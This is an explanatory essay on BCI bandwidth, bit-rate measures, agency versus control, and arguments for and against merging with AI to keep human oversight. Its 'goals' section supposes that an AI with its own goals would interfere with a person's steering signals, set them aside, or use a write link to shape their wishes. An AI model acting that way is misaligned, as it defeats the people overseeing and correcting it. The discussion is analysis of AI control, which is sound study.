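# The bandwidth of human-AI interfaces, and whether direct neural links would change human agency and oversight

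## What bandwidth, agency and oversight mean

The bandwidth of a human–AI interface is the rate at which information passes between a person and an AI system. People instruct AI systems by typing, speaking and pointing, and take in the results by reading and listening, all of which are much slower than communication between machines. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands or text, or that stimulates the brain, without using muscles or sense organs. Researchers have developed BCIs mostly for people with paralysis, but some technologists have broader aims. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) recounts that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, wants to raise the bandwidth between humans and machines to achieve a symbiosis with AI. Supporters hope that higher bandwidth would keep people in control of advanced AI. Critics respond that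 human thought is the slow part, or that a direct link would give an untrusted system access to the brain.

"Bandwidth" and "control" each have several meanings in this dispute, and a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

### Bits and information rate

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a typist is equally likely to press any of 26 letter keys, someone who guesses the key by halving the possibilities with each question will need a little under five questions on average. The keypress carries exactly log₂ 26 bits of information, or about 4.7.

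Real typing carries much less, because English is predictable. A reader who has seen "the next let" can easily guess what follows. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about an outcome. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) applies his estimate to an expert who types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second, or about 10 bits per second.

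An information rate is the number of bits per second by which a message or action reduces uncertainty, counting only distinctions that matter to the task. A typist also strikes some keys harder than others and sometimes yawns, but Zheng and Meister don't count these differences because they don't change the text. The force of a keystroke would count on a piano, where it changes the music. An information rate therefore always describes a person doing a particular task. Ten random letters a second would carry 47 bits, at 4.7 bits each, but a typist couldn't reach that rate by switching to random letters, because expert typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply without it. Based on many calculations of this kind, Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general, like expert typing, conveys about 10 bits per second.

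### The parts of a BCI

*Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control* (Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2002) describes the fixed order in which a signal passes through a BCI. A sensor records brain activity. Software called a decoder uses the recording to estimate what the user is trying to do or say. An application, such as an on-screen keyboard or a robotic arm, carries out the command. The user sees the result, and this feedback guides the next attempt.

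A recent implant shows what each step involves. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He had 256 electrodes in a part of the brain that normally helps to produce speech. The equipment sampled each electrode 30,000 times a second and reduced the samples to 512 numbers every hundredth of a second. The decoder multiplied those numbers by a table of learned weights to estimate the direction and speed he intended. To keep the cursor from jittering, it then blended that estimate with the cursor's previous velocity, which counted for about nine tenths of the result. A second decoder detected attempted clicks. He saw the cursor move and corrected its course.

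A BCI changes the role of the brain activity it records, so Wolpaw and colleagues reject the comparison to mind-reading. Activity that used to be a by-product becomes an output, which the user learns to shape by watching the results, much as people learn to speak or walk. In their system, users moved a cursor by strengthening or weakening a brain rhythm that scalp electrodes picked up. About 80% of them gained significant control within two to three weeks. Most began by imagining movements and needed the imagery less as they practised. The decoder also has to adapt to the user, so a BCI's performance depends on the user and decoder adjusting to each other.

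These devices have a read link, which carries signals from the brain to the machine. Users get feedback through ordinary eyesight. A write link carries signals from the machine to the brain by stimulating it. Jiang gives the example of a robotic arm whose user feels its touch through stimulation of the cortex and controls it better as a result. Some medical implants use both links at once. A device for epilepsy, for example, can detect abnormal activity and respond with a pulse. The patient gives no command at that moment, so this already does not quite fit the ordinary idea of a person operating a machine.

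### Two scores

BCIs differ so much in their signals, software and uses that it is hard to say which of two is better. Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2000), in *Brain–Computer Interface Technology*, their report on the field's first international meeting, proposed bit rate as a common yardstick. Their formula, which they derived from Shannon's theory, gives the bits in one selection:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

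N is the number of options and P is the probability that the BCI selects the one the user wants. The first term is the information a perfect selection conveys, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. For 26 letters at 90% accuracy, the sum is 4.70 − 0.14 − 0.80, or about 3.8 bits. Dividing by the time per selection gives the bit rate. At 12 selections a minute, which was typical of several systems in 2000, the rate is about 0.75 bits per second.

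Under this formula, raising a BCI's accuracy from 80% to 90% when there are two options nearly doubles the information conveyed per selection, from 0.28 bits to 0.53. Wolpaw and colleagues complained that BCI publications had usually given too little attention to this effect of accuracy.

The formula holds only if the user is equally likely to want any option, accuracy is the same for every option, and errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. These assumptions greatly reduce the data a researcher must collect, but *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, a 2013 review, warns of unexpected results when they don't hold. The third assumption fails in one of the most common designs, a grid of letters whose rows and columns flash in turn while the computer looks for the brain's response to the wanted letter. Errors there tend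 to land in neighbouring rows and columns, so *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* (2013) treats the formula as invalid for such grids. My example of 26 letters breaks the first assumption if the user writes English. The formula gives 3.8 bits per letter, but English text contains only about 1 bit per character.

The grid task avoids this problem by leaving language out. Pandarinath and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, showed their three participants a grid of six by six squares. One square, which the computer chose at random, turned green. The participant steered a cursor to it and selected it, and another square lit up at once, for two minutes. The score is:

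B = log₂(N − 1) × max(S − 2E, 0) / t

N is the number of squares, S the number of selections, E the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. Each error counts twice because a wrong letter on a keyboard takes another keystroke to delete. Kao and colleagues (2015) ran the task with monkeys and note in *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* that a user who is right half the time therefore scores zero. The −1 is there because one key on a real keyboard would have to be the delete key.

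A 35 by 35 grid has 1,225 squares, and each net correct selection counts as log₂ 1,224, or about 10.3 bits. Someone who makes 30 selections in a minute and gets three wrong has 24 net correct selections (27 right minus 3 wrong), or 0.4 a second, and scores 4.1 bits per second.

The two formulas nearly agree for an accurate user. With 26 options and 90% accuracy, the grid formula gives 3.7 bits per selection and Wolpaw's gives 3.8. At 50% accuracy, the grid formula gives zero, while Wolpaw's still gives 1.4 bits. Selections that are right half the time still contain information that a good enough error-correcting code could recover, but a person correcting errors one by one would never finish a sentence.

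The choice of task also affects the score. *A high-performance keyboard neural prosthesis enabled by task optimization*, a study of two monkeys by Nuyujukian, Fan and colleagues, found that changing the settings of an on-screen keyboard significantly changed the bit rate. Singer-Clark and colleagues' participant averaged 1.67 bits per second on a 6-by-6 grid and 2.90 on a 14-by-14 grid, a gain of 74%. Most of the gain came from the size of the grid, because a selection is worth 5.1 bits on the small grid and 7.6 on the large one. Net correct selections per second rose only from 0.33 to 0.38, and the researchers had also changed a cursor-speed setting between the two. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* (2025), one participant's best bit rate was 1.13 with 8 targets and 4.15 with 255. A finer grid does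 not raise the score without limit, because small squares are harder to hit. Still, comparing two scores from different grids reveals little about which implant is better.

### Three things called bandwidth

Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people call bandwidth, and even a carefully measured bit rate covers only one of them. Raw capacity is how much an interface can physically record or stimulate, given features such as its number of electrodes and samples per second. Decodable neural information is what software can reliably tell apart in the recording. Authorised output is the part the user has selected or confirmed as their own.

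These measures differ by orders of magnitude. According to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX, Neuralink's implant collects about 200 million bits per second from 1,024 electrodes and can transmit about 1 million by Bluetooth. The site also reports that the first user's best grid score by July 2024 was 9.51 bits per second. Only about 15% of his electrodes were active at the time, but even after adjusting for that, the recording rate was about three million times his score.

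Most of those recorded bits are noise or are unrelated to the cursor. Some of the rest may be information the user never meant to send. A decoder might pick up a word the brain has prepared as one of several candidates, a movement the user is about to cancel, or an emotion the user would rather keep private. A speech BCI has to separate the words its user is trying to say from words the user is silently reading, imagining or holding back, because a device that printed all of them would convey a lot of decodable information but be very hard to communicate with.

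Jiang makes a similar distinction for write links. A device may stimulate many points in the brain but produce fewer sensations that the person can tell apart, and the person may be able to learn from or act on even fewer.

Extra electrodes may still be useful, because the user's intention is spread thinly through noisy neural activity and recovering even a slow stream of choices may require a very detailed recording. Jiang expects better hardware to bring large gains at first, then diminishing returns as the main limit becomes how fast the user can form and confirm choices. The argument is conceptual, and Jiang leaves open how fast the stream of thought behind those choices might be.

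Grid scores probably overstate authorised output too, because the computer chooses the target and the participant never has to decide what to say. Wolpaw and colleagues noted in 2002 that laboratory BCIs usually give users the message to send, whereas in real life users choose it themselves.

### Agency, control and oversight

Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. Actual control is the degree to which the outcome would have differed if the user had intended something else. Researchers can learn about the feeling by asking users, but to learn about control they have to vary what the user intends or examine how the device computes its output.

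The two usually go together, but the way Singer-Clark and colleagues calibrated their decoder shows how they can occur separately. At first the computer moved the cursor to each lit target by itself, while the participant attempted the matching movement and the decoder learned from his brain activity. As the decoder improved, the cursor followed a weighted mixture of his decoded intention and a push straight towards the target. This is shared control, in which user and machine both contribute to one action. The computer's share eventually fell to zero.

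If a user doesn't know that a computer is assisting her, and the cursor moves to the green square just as she tries to move it there, she has every reason to feel that she did it. But with the assistance at full strength, the cursor would have gone to the green square even if she had wanted the one beside it. She has a sense of agency without any actual control. She cannot discover this as long as she wants the target the computer has already selected, which will happen more often as the computer gets better at predicting what she wants.

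Oversight is a person's work of noticing, judging, and correcting or stopping what an AI system does. It makes different demands from steering a cursor. Suppose an AI agent booking a trip chooses the wrong date. The traveller needs to notice the date, judge that it is wrong and cancel the booking. Cancelling takes a single yes-or-no command, which is easy to give with a mouse. It is harder to take in and understand what the agent has done, and a faster read link would not help with that. A write link might, if it could deliver information in a form that people absorb faster than text or speech.

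The case for neural links therefore depends on whether the hands and voice, the decoder, or the speed of forming decisions limits bandwidth. If the hands and voice are the bottleneck, an implant should let a healthy person produce more authorised output than a keyboard or microphone does on the same task. If forming decisions is the bottleneck, extra electrodes will make a BCI more reliable without making its user much faster. Even if implants raise the limit, it remains uncertain whether people would gain control, meaning that outcomes would follow their intentions more closely and they would miss fewer of an AI system's mistakes.

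## Arguments for and against merging with AI through a faster link

"Merging" with AI has no agreed meaning. People who favour it usually picture a BCI connecting a person and an AI system so closely that the two act as one, and they argue that this would keep people in control of advanced AI. The argument needs four premises, and few of its supporters state them all:

1. The interface, and not the brain, limits how fast people exchange information with machines.
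2. A faster link would keep people useful to AI systems and in command of them.
3. The joined system would take its goals from its human part.
4. The technology will arrive before people lose control of AI.

Researchers can test the claim about the interface by measuring how fast people take in information and make choices. The claim about timing is a forecast, so later events will show whether it is right. Researchers could partly test whether a faster link improves command by giving people faster and slower connections to the same AI system and counting the mistakes they catch, although the result might not carry over to a more capable system. The claim about goals is harder to test, because researchers would first have to define what it means for a goal to come from the human part.

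### From symbiosis to "the merge"

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. People would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. Licklider had better displays and programming languages in mind, not implants. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does.

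Tim Urban's 2017 essay about Neuralink, on the blog Wait But Why, describes merging with AI through a computer inside the head. Musk told Urban that AI could become a "tertiary layer" of the mind that would feel as much a part of the person as the existing layers. niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which Urban tries to imagine this. At first Urban could only picture an outside voice talking in his head, but then the idea "clicked" and he decided that the AI would simply be him. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, commented under the post that Urban's argument was the best of its kind he had seen but had not convinced him. niplav was not convinced either, and could not tell from the passage how the merging was supposed to work.

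Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 without relying on bandwidth. In *The Merge*, he argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for humans and AI to be one team whose members care about each other. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and says it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

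Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, came to favor merging by ruling out the alternatives. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) doubts that people would trust any single world body to control superintelligent AI. In each of nine Twitter polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying such AI by ten years for everyone to letting any one group monopolize it. He also considers a balance of power among many AIs, but expects the strongest to pull ahead, and thinks even a stable balance might leave humans as pets. He therefore prefers tools that extend human thinking, starting with drawing software in which artist and AI take turns, then brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually uploading human minds to computers.

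Altman has since helped to found a company with this aim. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says OpenAI invested because technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want. OpenAI does not claim there that BCIs would keep AI under control. It expects AI to interpret users' intentions from "limited and noisy signals", so some of the link's output would be the AI's guess at what the user meant.

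Existing implants are a long way from merging people with AI. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Ashlee Vance calls Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, the closest thing there is to a cyborg. Arbaugh's implant reads his intention to move a cursor, but he still receives AI output through a screen, like everyone else.

### The speed of thought

Musk made his version of the argument in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that an AI able to communicate at terabits per second would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words, and that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". He expected Neuralink's users to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within about five years.

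Musk also estimated that people average less than one bit per second over a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in that time. A token is roughly a word, and a word carries more than one bit. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, a five-letter word carries about five bits, so anyone who produces fewer than about 17,000 words a day averages less than one bit per second. His estimate is therefore reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the interface limits communication. The average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not speaking or writing to anyone, and a faster channel wouldn't change that.

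Musk's megabit forecast could refer to raw capacity or to authorised output. If he meant raw capacity, Neuralink already had it, according to ElonX's figure for the implant's Bluetooth link. But he compared his figure with typing and speaking, which suggests he meant authorised output. In that case, he was predicting a rise of about 100,000 times over Arbaugh's best grid score of 9.51 bits per second. A megabit per second of English would be around 200,000 words, or roughly two novels, every second. A device might well extract that much data from a brain, but its user could not have composed or checked the words in that second.

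Musk's better argument is that words are a poor measure of what people have to say. A speaker compresses a concept into a few syllables and hopes the listener will rebuild something close to it. Much gets lost, and Musk says the compression takes up a lot of the brain's work. A link that picked up the concept before the speaker turned it into words might avoid both the loss and the work.

He then conceded that having to compress a thought may be helpful, because it forces people to work out what is essential in it. He thought that people with a faster link would very probably become more verbose, as programmers did when memory became cheap. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas an iPhone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up megabytes. He added that people still prefer the bigger computer. But if much of the extra traffic is padding,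 the information rate rises by less than the data rate. It also isn't clear that people always have a complete thought before they put it into words. Many find out what they think by trying to write it down, and a link couldn't transmit a thought its user had not yet had.

Carl Shulman, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, says in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that the bottleneck is "human thinking speeds, not communication bandwidth". He offers this as an impression and gives no measurements. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, which would support his view if thought rather than muscle limits that rate.

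Nick Bostrom had made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so a person who wants more data can look at a screen instead of having surgery. The brain takes longer to make sense of the data than to receive it. Bostrom also doubted that people could transmit concepts directly, because each brain develops its own way of representing them. A decoder might learn to translate concepts between one brain and a machine, as decoders already do for movement and speech, so I take this as a reason to expect difficulty rather than as proof that it can't work.

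Buterin's case is mostly about delay, not bits per second. He expects BCIs to shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and to reduce the mental effort of asking a computer for help. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that one prompt is enough to make an AI picture that impresses people, but getting the particular picture he wants can take 20 rounds of correction. If each round takes him five seconds to type and ten seconds to look at the result and decide what is wrong, an instant link would cut the job from 5 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds. That saving is worth having, but he would still need the ten seconds in each round to look and decide.

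### Keeping up with the machine

Even if the brain could communicate much faster, Musk's own numbers would still leave a large gap. An AI communicating at a terabit per second is a trillion times faster than a person at one bit per second. A megabit-per-second link would reduce that ratio to a million to one, and the AI would still have to wait for the person.

niplav makes the general point that a BCI speeds up interaction by a constant factor. If it makes people twice as good at supervising an AI system, the advantage disappears once the system becomes twice as capable. Nor does it give them anything new to do. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's behaviour or inspect its internal workings, and a person with an implant would do the same things sooner. niplav allows that enough extra speed could amount to a difference in kind. Someone who could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened,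 for instance, might catch a bad plan before the AI acted on it. Such a person would have to understand the reasoning at that speed, however, which brings back the question of how fast people think.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, argued that the human part of a human-AI hybrid would become a burden, just as someone who wants to fly from New York to London as fast as possible does not build a machine around a bird. The competition that forces companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human, unless governments somehow banned AI systems that work alone.

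Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify, and that much of what brings success in the world is political and social skill, for which evolution has prepared people well. He added that developers already build the aeroplane around the bird, in the sense that they train AI on terabytes of text and video made by humans. This shows that human knowledge is valuable to AI, but the AI gets that knowledge from the recordings, much as aircraft designers learned from birds without making them part of the aircraft.

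Buterin granted that competition might undo his plan in the long run. He took seriously a scenario from Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which uploaded minds compete so hard that the ones that survive may be less and less conscious. He worried about ordinary humans because he thought whoever hands all decisions to the machines will win. That argument also applies to a hybrid that stops to consult its human half.

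Something can be useful to an AI system without controlling it, as a graphics chip is. Buterin's essay does address control, arguing that people who give feedback at every step of a decision have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, which gives the AI less chance to do something nobody wanted. This seems right to me, but it supports frequent human feedback, which people can give through a keyboard. An implant helps only to the extent that typing is what makes the feedback too slow.

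A BCI that also writes to the brain could leave people worse off. Shulman objects to giving an advanced AI read and write access to human brains if people don't trust it. If they do trust it, he sees little need for the link, because an AI that is trying to help will understand speech very well. This is a strong argument, though in practice people may trust a system for some purposes and not for others. niplav adds that humans have long experience of manipulation through speech, but none of an adversary acting directly on their neurons. A link that only reads would avoid that danger, although the AI could still learn a great deal about human psychology from it.

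Buterin accepts that BCIs are dangerous and wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead their development. He asked whether people would want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to hold their uploaded minds. Open code would help users check what a company's device does to them, but it would protect them less from an AI system at the other end that finds its own ways to influence them. More broadly, Buterin argues that all these problems are worse with superintelligent AIs that operate independently of humans. That may be true, but people with implants would still live alongside those AIs unless something stopped others from building them.

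### Where the goals would come from

Much of the argument depends on the premise about goals, since a person who helps a powerful system pursue someone else's aims hasn't kept control of anything. Musk's answer is that humans could serve as a "source of will". The limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives, produces desires for things like food and sex. The cortex does the planning and is much smarter, yet it spends most of its effort satisfying those desires. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and Musk's example was the computing power behind Tinder. He suggested that in a benign scenario, AI might likewise be trying to make the human limbic system happy. In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the post that Shulman was answering, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb similarly hoped that people might become "something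 like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex", the amygdala being one of the limbic structures.

The cortex is an example of a clever system serving a simpler one. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a theory by Byrnes that suggests why. In this theory, the brain has a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and reward signals that determine what the first one learns. (The split isn't quite Musk's, since the hippocampus, which textbooks often count as limbic, belongs to the learning subsystem.) If Byrnes is right, the cortex serves the older drives because they train it, and the speed of the connection between them has little to do with it.

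An AI system would already be largely trained before the merger. Its developer has chosen the data and the rewards, and connecting it to a brain gives it more information about a person without giving it the person's goals. For the human to act as the steering subsystem, signals from the human would have to keep shaping what the machine pursues, and the machine would have to not interfere with those signals. niplav sees no reason to expect an AI with its own goals to meet the second condition. If the person can interfere with its plans, it will achieve its goals better with the person out of the way. niplav assumes here that the AI is a maximiser, meaning that it pursues one objective as far as it can, and the argument is weaker for systems that don't behave like that. But defenders of merging still need to explain why another kind of system would adopt the person's goals.

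A write link, which lets the AI stimulate the brain, creates a further problem because the AI could choose both the person's wishes and the outcomes that match them. Suppose a joined system decides to dam a river, but would have left it alone if the person had wanted that. The person seems to have actual control, but the AI may have produced their wish for a dam.

A machine can shape a person's decisions without stimulating the brain. People's goals are often vague, such as wanting the town to prosper, and it takes reasoning to get from such a goal to a plan to build a dam. If the machine does most of that reasoning, its reasoning determines which options the person hears about and what consequences they expect. The person may supply the original goal and approve the result but contribute very little to the content of the decision.

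Urban's essay describes what a merger would feel like. When the AI solved a problem, he wrote, the user would think "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal debate. This sense of agency isn't evidence that the user would still be making the decisions, because a person whose AI had taken them over without their noticing might feel the same.

Altman's essay contains some evidence against the premise. He argues that the merge has already begun, citing phones that direct what people do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. He found it very hard to resist the algorithms, and was addicted to the internet until he made an effort to stop. By his description, people in this early merger took their goals from the machine.

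Some older writers expected the human share of a human–AI hybrid to shrink until it hardly mattered. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, collected several of these views in a comment on niplav's post, quoting a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. Hugo de Garis argued that the electronic part of a hybrid would be so much larger than the biological part that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Shulman similarly expects human–AI cyborgs to become "basically AI systems" as the AI improves and the brain stays as it is. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the outcome depended on the method. An extension that worked like the brain and grew into it gradually might preserve a person's values, while a connection to very different software might produce "cyborg values" instead.

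In defense of merging, Dean Ball's newsletter post *A Personal Update* suggests that it would help by "inextricably conjoining the interests" of humans and AI. Sharing a fate gives two parties only some interests in common. A driver and a passenger both want to avoid a crash, but they may disagree about where to go. It's also unclear whether humans and AI would share a fate, since software can usually run on another computer.

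The other reply is more practical. A contributor to *Digital humans vs merge with AI?* favours links that need no surgery and insists that people should be able to disconnect, take a long break and then reconnect. During the break, a person could judge with an unassisted mind what the joined system had been doing. The contributor still considers it highly uncertain what kind of hybrid would result. The breaks would be less useful if the AI's influence lasted after the link was off, or if its reasoning was too difficult to follow without the link.

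### Arriving in time

If Musk's five-year forecast is right, some patients will have a megabit link in their heads around 2029. He said in the same interview that healthy people should wait until thousands of users have had implants for years with minimal risk, though he wanted to give patients better-than-normal communication in the meantime. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, Merge Labs is still in an early research phase and admits that it has a long way to go.

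Wiblin thought in 2024 that dangerous AI might well arrive within five or ten years, and that BCIs would take longer. In *We have to upgrade*, McCaleb describes the same race, between how long people need to upgrade themselves and how long they can stay in control. One commenter on the post had begun a neuroscience PhD hoping that substantial enhancement was 15 to 30 years away. A few years in, the commenter thought 50 to 75 years more likely and expected advanced AI sooner than before. The commenter left to study machine learning, then moved to AI safety full time as the expected arrival of advanced AI drew closer still. The commenter argues that delaying the loss of control over AI is now easier than speeding up research on enhancement.

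Altman has suggested that AI itself could shorten the wait. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his 2025 prediction that the world might go from a breakthrough in materials science one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. AI may well accelerate the research this much, but if people need very advanced AI to build the link, they have to keep that AI under control without the link. In an earlier comment that Long quotes, Shulman similarly objected that creating a safe AI through a BCI basically requires having a safe AI to connect to.

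A link that arrived in time might not stay useful for long. Ray Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, thought it would let people keep pace with AI for a couple of extra decades. Shulman expects the available enhancements to stay useful for a few weeks or months, because he thinks AI will improve very rapidly once it does AI research. He concludes that BCIs would have to help early, by improving people's decisions about the first very capable systems.

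### Brain data without a merger

BCIs might help with AI safety even if people don't merge with AI. niplav credits Long with separating three proposals that people tend to confuse: enhancing human intelligence, merging with AI, and using BCIs to aid alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. Under the third proposal, BCIs would supply data. Developers now train AI on what people write and which answers they prefer, and a brain recording might reveal more about the reasons for a preference than a click does.

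*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours exploring such ideas. They proposed using brain recordings to build a map of human values that an AI could consult, or to reward an AI according to how people's brains respond to actions it is considering. Neither proposal requires the AI to write to anyone's brain or the person to keep up with the AI, so both avoid most of the objections to merging.

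niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's ultimate values in a form an AI could use, separate from their habits and their means to other ends. An AI reading raw brain responses would also pick up reactions the person has not endorsed. Someone may feel a flash of envy at a friend's success yet sincerely wish the friend well, and an AI that learned from the envy would learn the wrong thing. People would need some way to tell the system which reactions they stand by, and they would probably do that in words.

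The other proposal is to enhance the people who work on AI safety. niplav speculates that an implant might let a researcher hold 11 items in mind instead of 7, or send a colleague a complete mental model without having to explain it. Shulman doubts that adults would see large gains, since much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is developing. Researchers trying to make AI more powerful could also buy the implants, and safety work would then gain no advantage unless a company such as Neuralink reserved them for safety researchers.

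The workshop's participants ranked their ideas by likely benefit, feasibility and speed. The ideas they expected to help most were also the ones they rated least feasible and slowest. The exception was "cyborgism", which interleaves human thought with AI-generated thought and so comes closest to a merger. They rated it slow and hard to achieve, without a correspondingly large benefit. These rankings record the opinions of small groups after a short discussion, but the participants had come to look for ways neurotechnology could help, so they were unlikely to be biased against it.

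Shulman's example of a useful BCI is a device that reads the brains of political leaders, with no connection to an AI. If the leaders of the United States and China signed a treaty on advanced AI, the device might let each verify that the other was telling the truth about the treaty.

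## Theory: how much information control requires

Supporters of merging assume that people need a fast channel to control a fast machine. Several theorems about how much information a controller needs partly support this assumption. A controller that gets too few bits per second will fail, whatever its strategy. But the rate it needs depends on how quickly errors grow, which may have little to do with how quickly the machine communicates.

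### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In the 1950s he worked out how many different responses a regulator needs.

Suppose a boat has to pass under the middle of a bridge. A gust pushes it 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres to the right, and the helmsman can steer it 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres back to the left. The table gives the boat's final position in metres from the middle, with negative numbers for the left side.

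| Gust | Steer 0 | Steer 1 | Steer 2 | Steer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A helmsman with all four responses can cancel every gust. If the rudder sticks and he can steer only 0 or 2 metres, he can at best finish in the middle after two gusts and a metre off after the other two. The numbers in each column all differ, so a single response never brings two gusts to the same place. With two responses, four gusts must therefore lead to at least two outcomes.

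Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measured it as a logarithm, which gives bits. His law of requisite variety is then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

The four gusts have 2 bits of variety and the two responses have 1, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcome.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects a stronger version that people often quote, in which a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Its reason is that some disturbances die out without any response, as small gusts might against a boat with a heavy keel. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

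Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other methods of control. Ashby said the law owed nothing to experiment, since it only describes how one can arrange a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes. The law therefore can't show that people need more bandwidth to control AI until someone fills in that table for a real AI system.

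A person at a keyboard can already type billions of different sentences, so a shortage of possible responses is unlikely to be the main problem, but speed may be. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, extend Ashby's idea to time using the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Its heater may be powerful enough for any blizzard, but the room will still freeze. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, likewise notes that a regulator with a good strategy and enough power will fail if its information channel is too slow.

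### The data-rate theorem

The data-rate theorem puts a number on "too slow". It applies to systems in which errors grow unless something corrects them, like a broomstick balanced on a fingertip. In the simplest case, one number x measures the error, and at each step

x(next) = λx + u,

where u is the controller's correction and λ is the factor by which the error would otherwise multiply. If λ is between −1 and 1, errors shrink by themselves. If it is outside that range, the system is unstable.

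A more complicated system can drift in several independent ways, called modes, each with its own λ. The theorem says that a controller can stabilise the system only if the channel carries more than

Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the unstable modes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions, and Nair and Evans with one for systems subject to random noise.

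To see why, suppose the error doubles at each step, so that λ is 2 and the theorem requires more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. If the broomstick's tip could be anywhere within an 8-centimetre range, one step later the range is 16 centimetres. One bit can identify which half the tip is in, which brings the range back to 8. At one bit per step, then, the uncertainty never shrinks, and the controller can't remove any that a new disturbance adds. Two bits can identify which quarter of the 16 centimetres the tip is in, which cuts the range to 4, so the uncertainty halves at every step.

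Zheng and Meister estimated the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. If a system's error doubles every second, a controller needs 1 bit per second to contain it, so 10 bits per second is ten times the required rate. Each second, the uncertainty doubles, and 10 bits of information can then reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

If the error doubles 100 times a second, the controller needs more than 100 bits per second. Suppose it receives only 10. In the first tenth of a second, an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles ten times, to about a metre, and the single bit the controller receives can only halve it. The remaining half-metre of uncertainty keeps growing. A controller with 10 bits per second can keep up only if errors take longer than a tenth of a second to double.

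These examples show why Musk's comparison between a terabit-per-second AI and a one-bit-per-second human is misleading. The control rate the theorem requires does not depend on how much data the controlled system exchanges with other machines. An AI system could process terabits while its mistakes stayed the same size, and a person could correct them slowly. A much simpler share-trading program could turn a small error into a ruinous one before anyone read the first alert.

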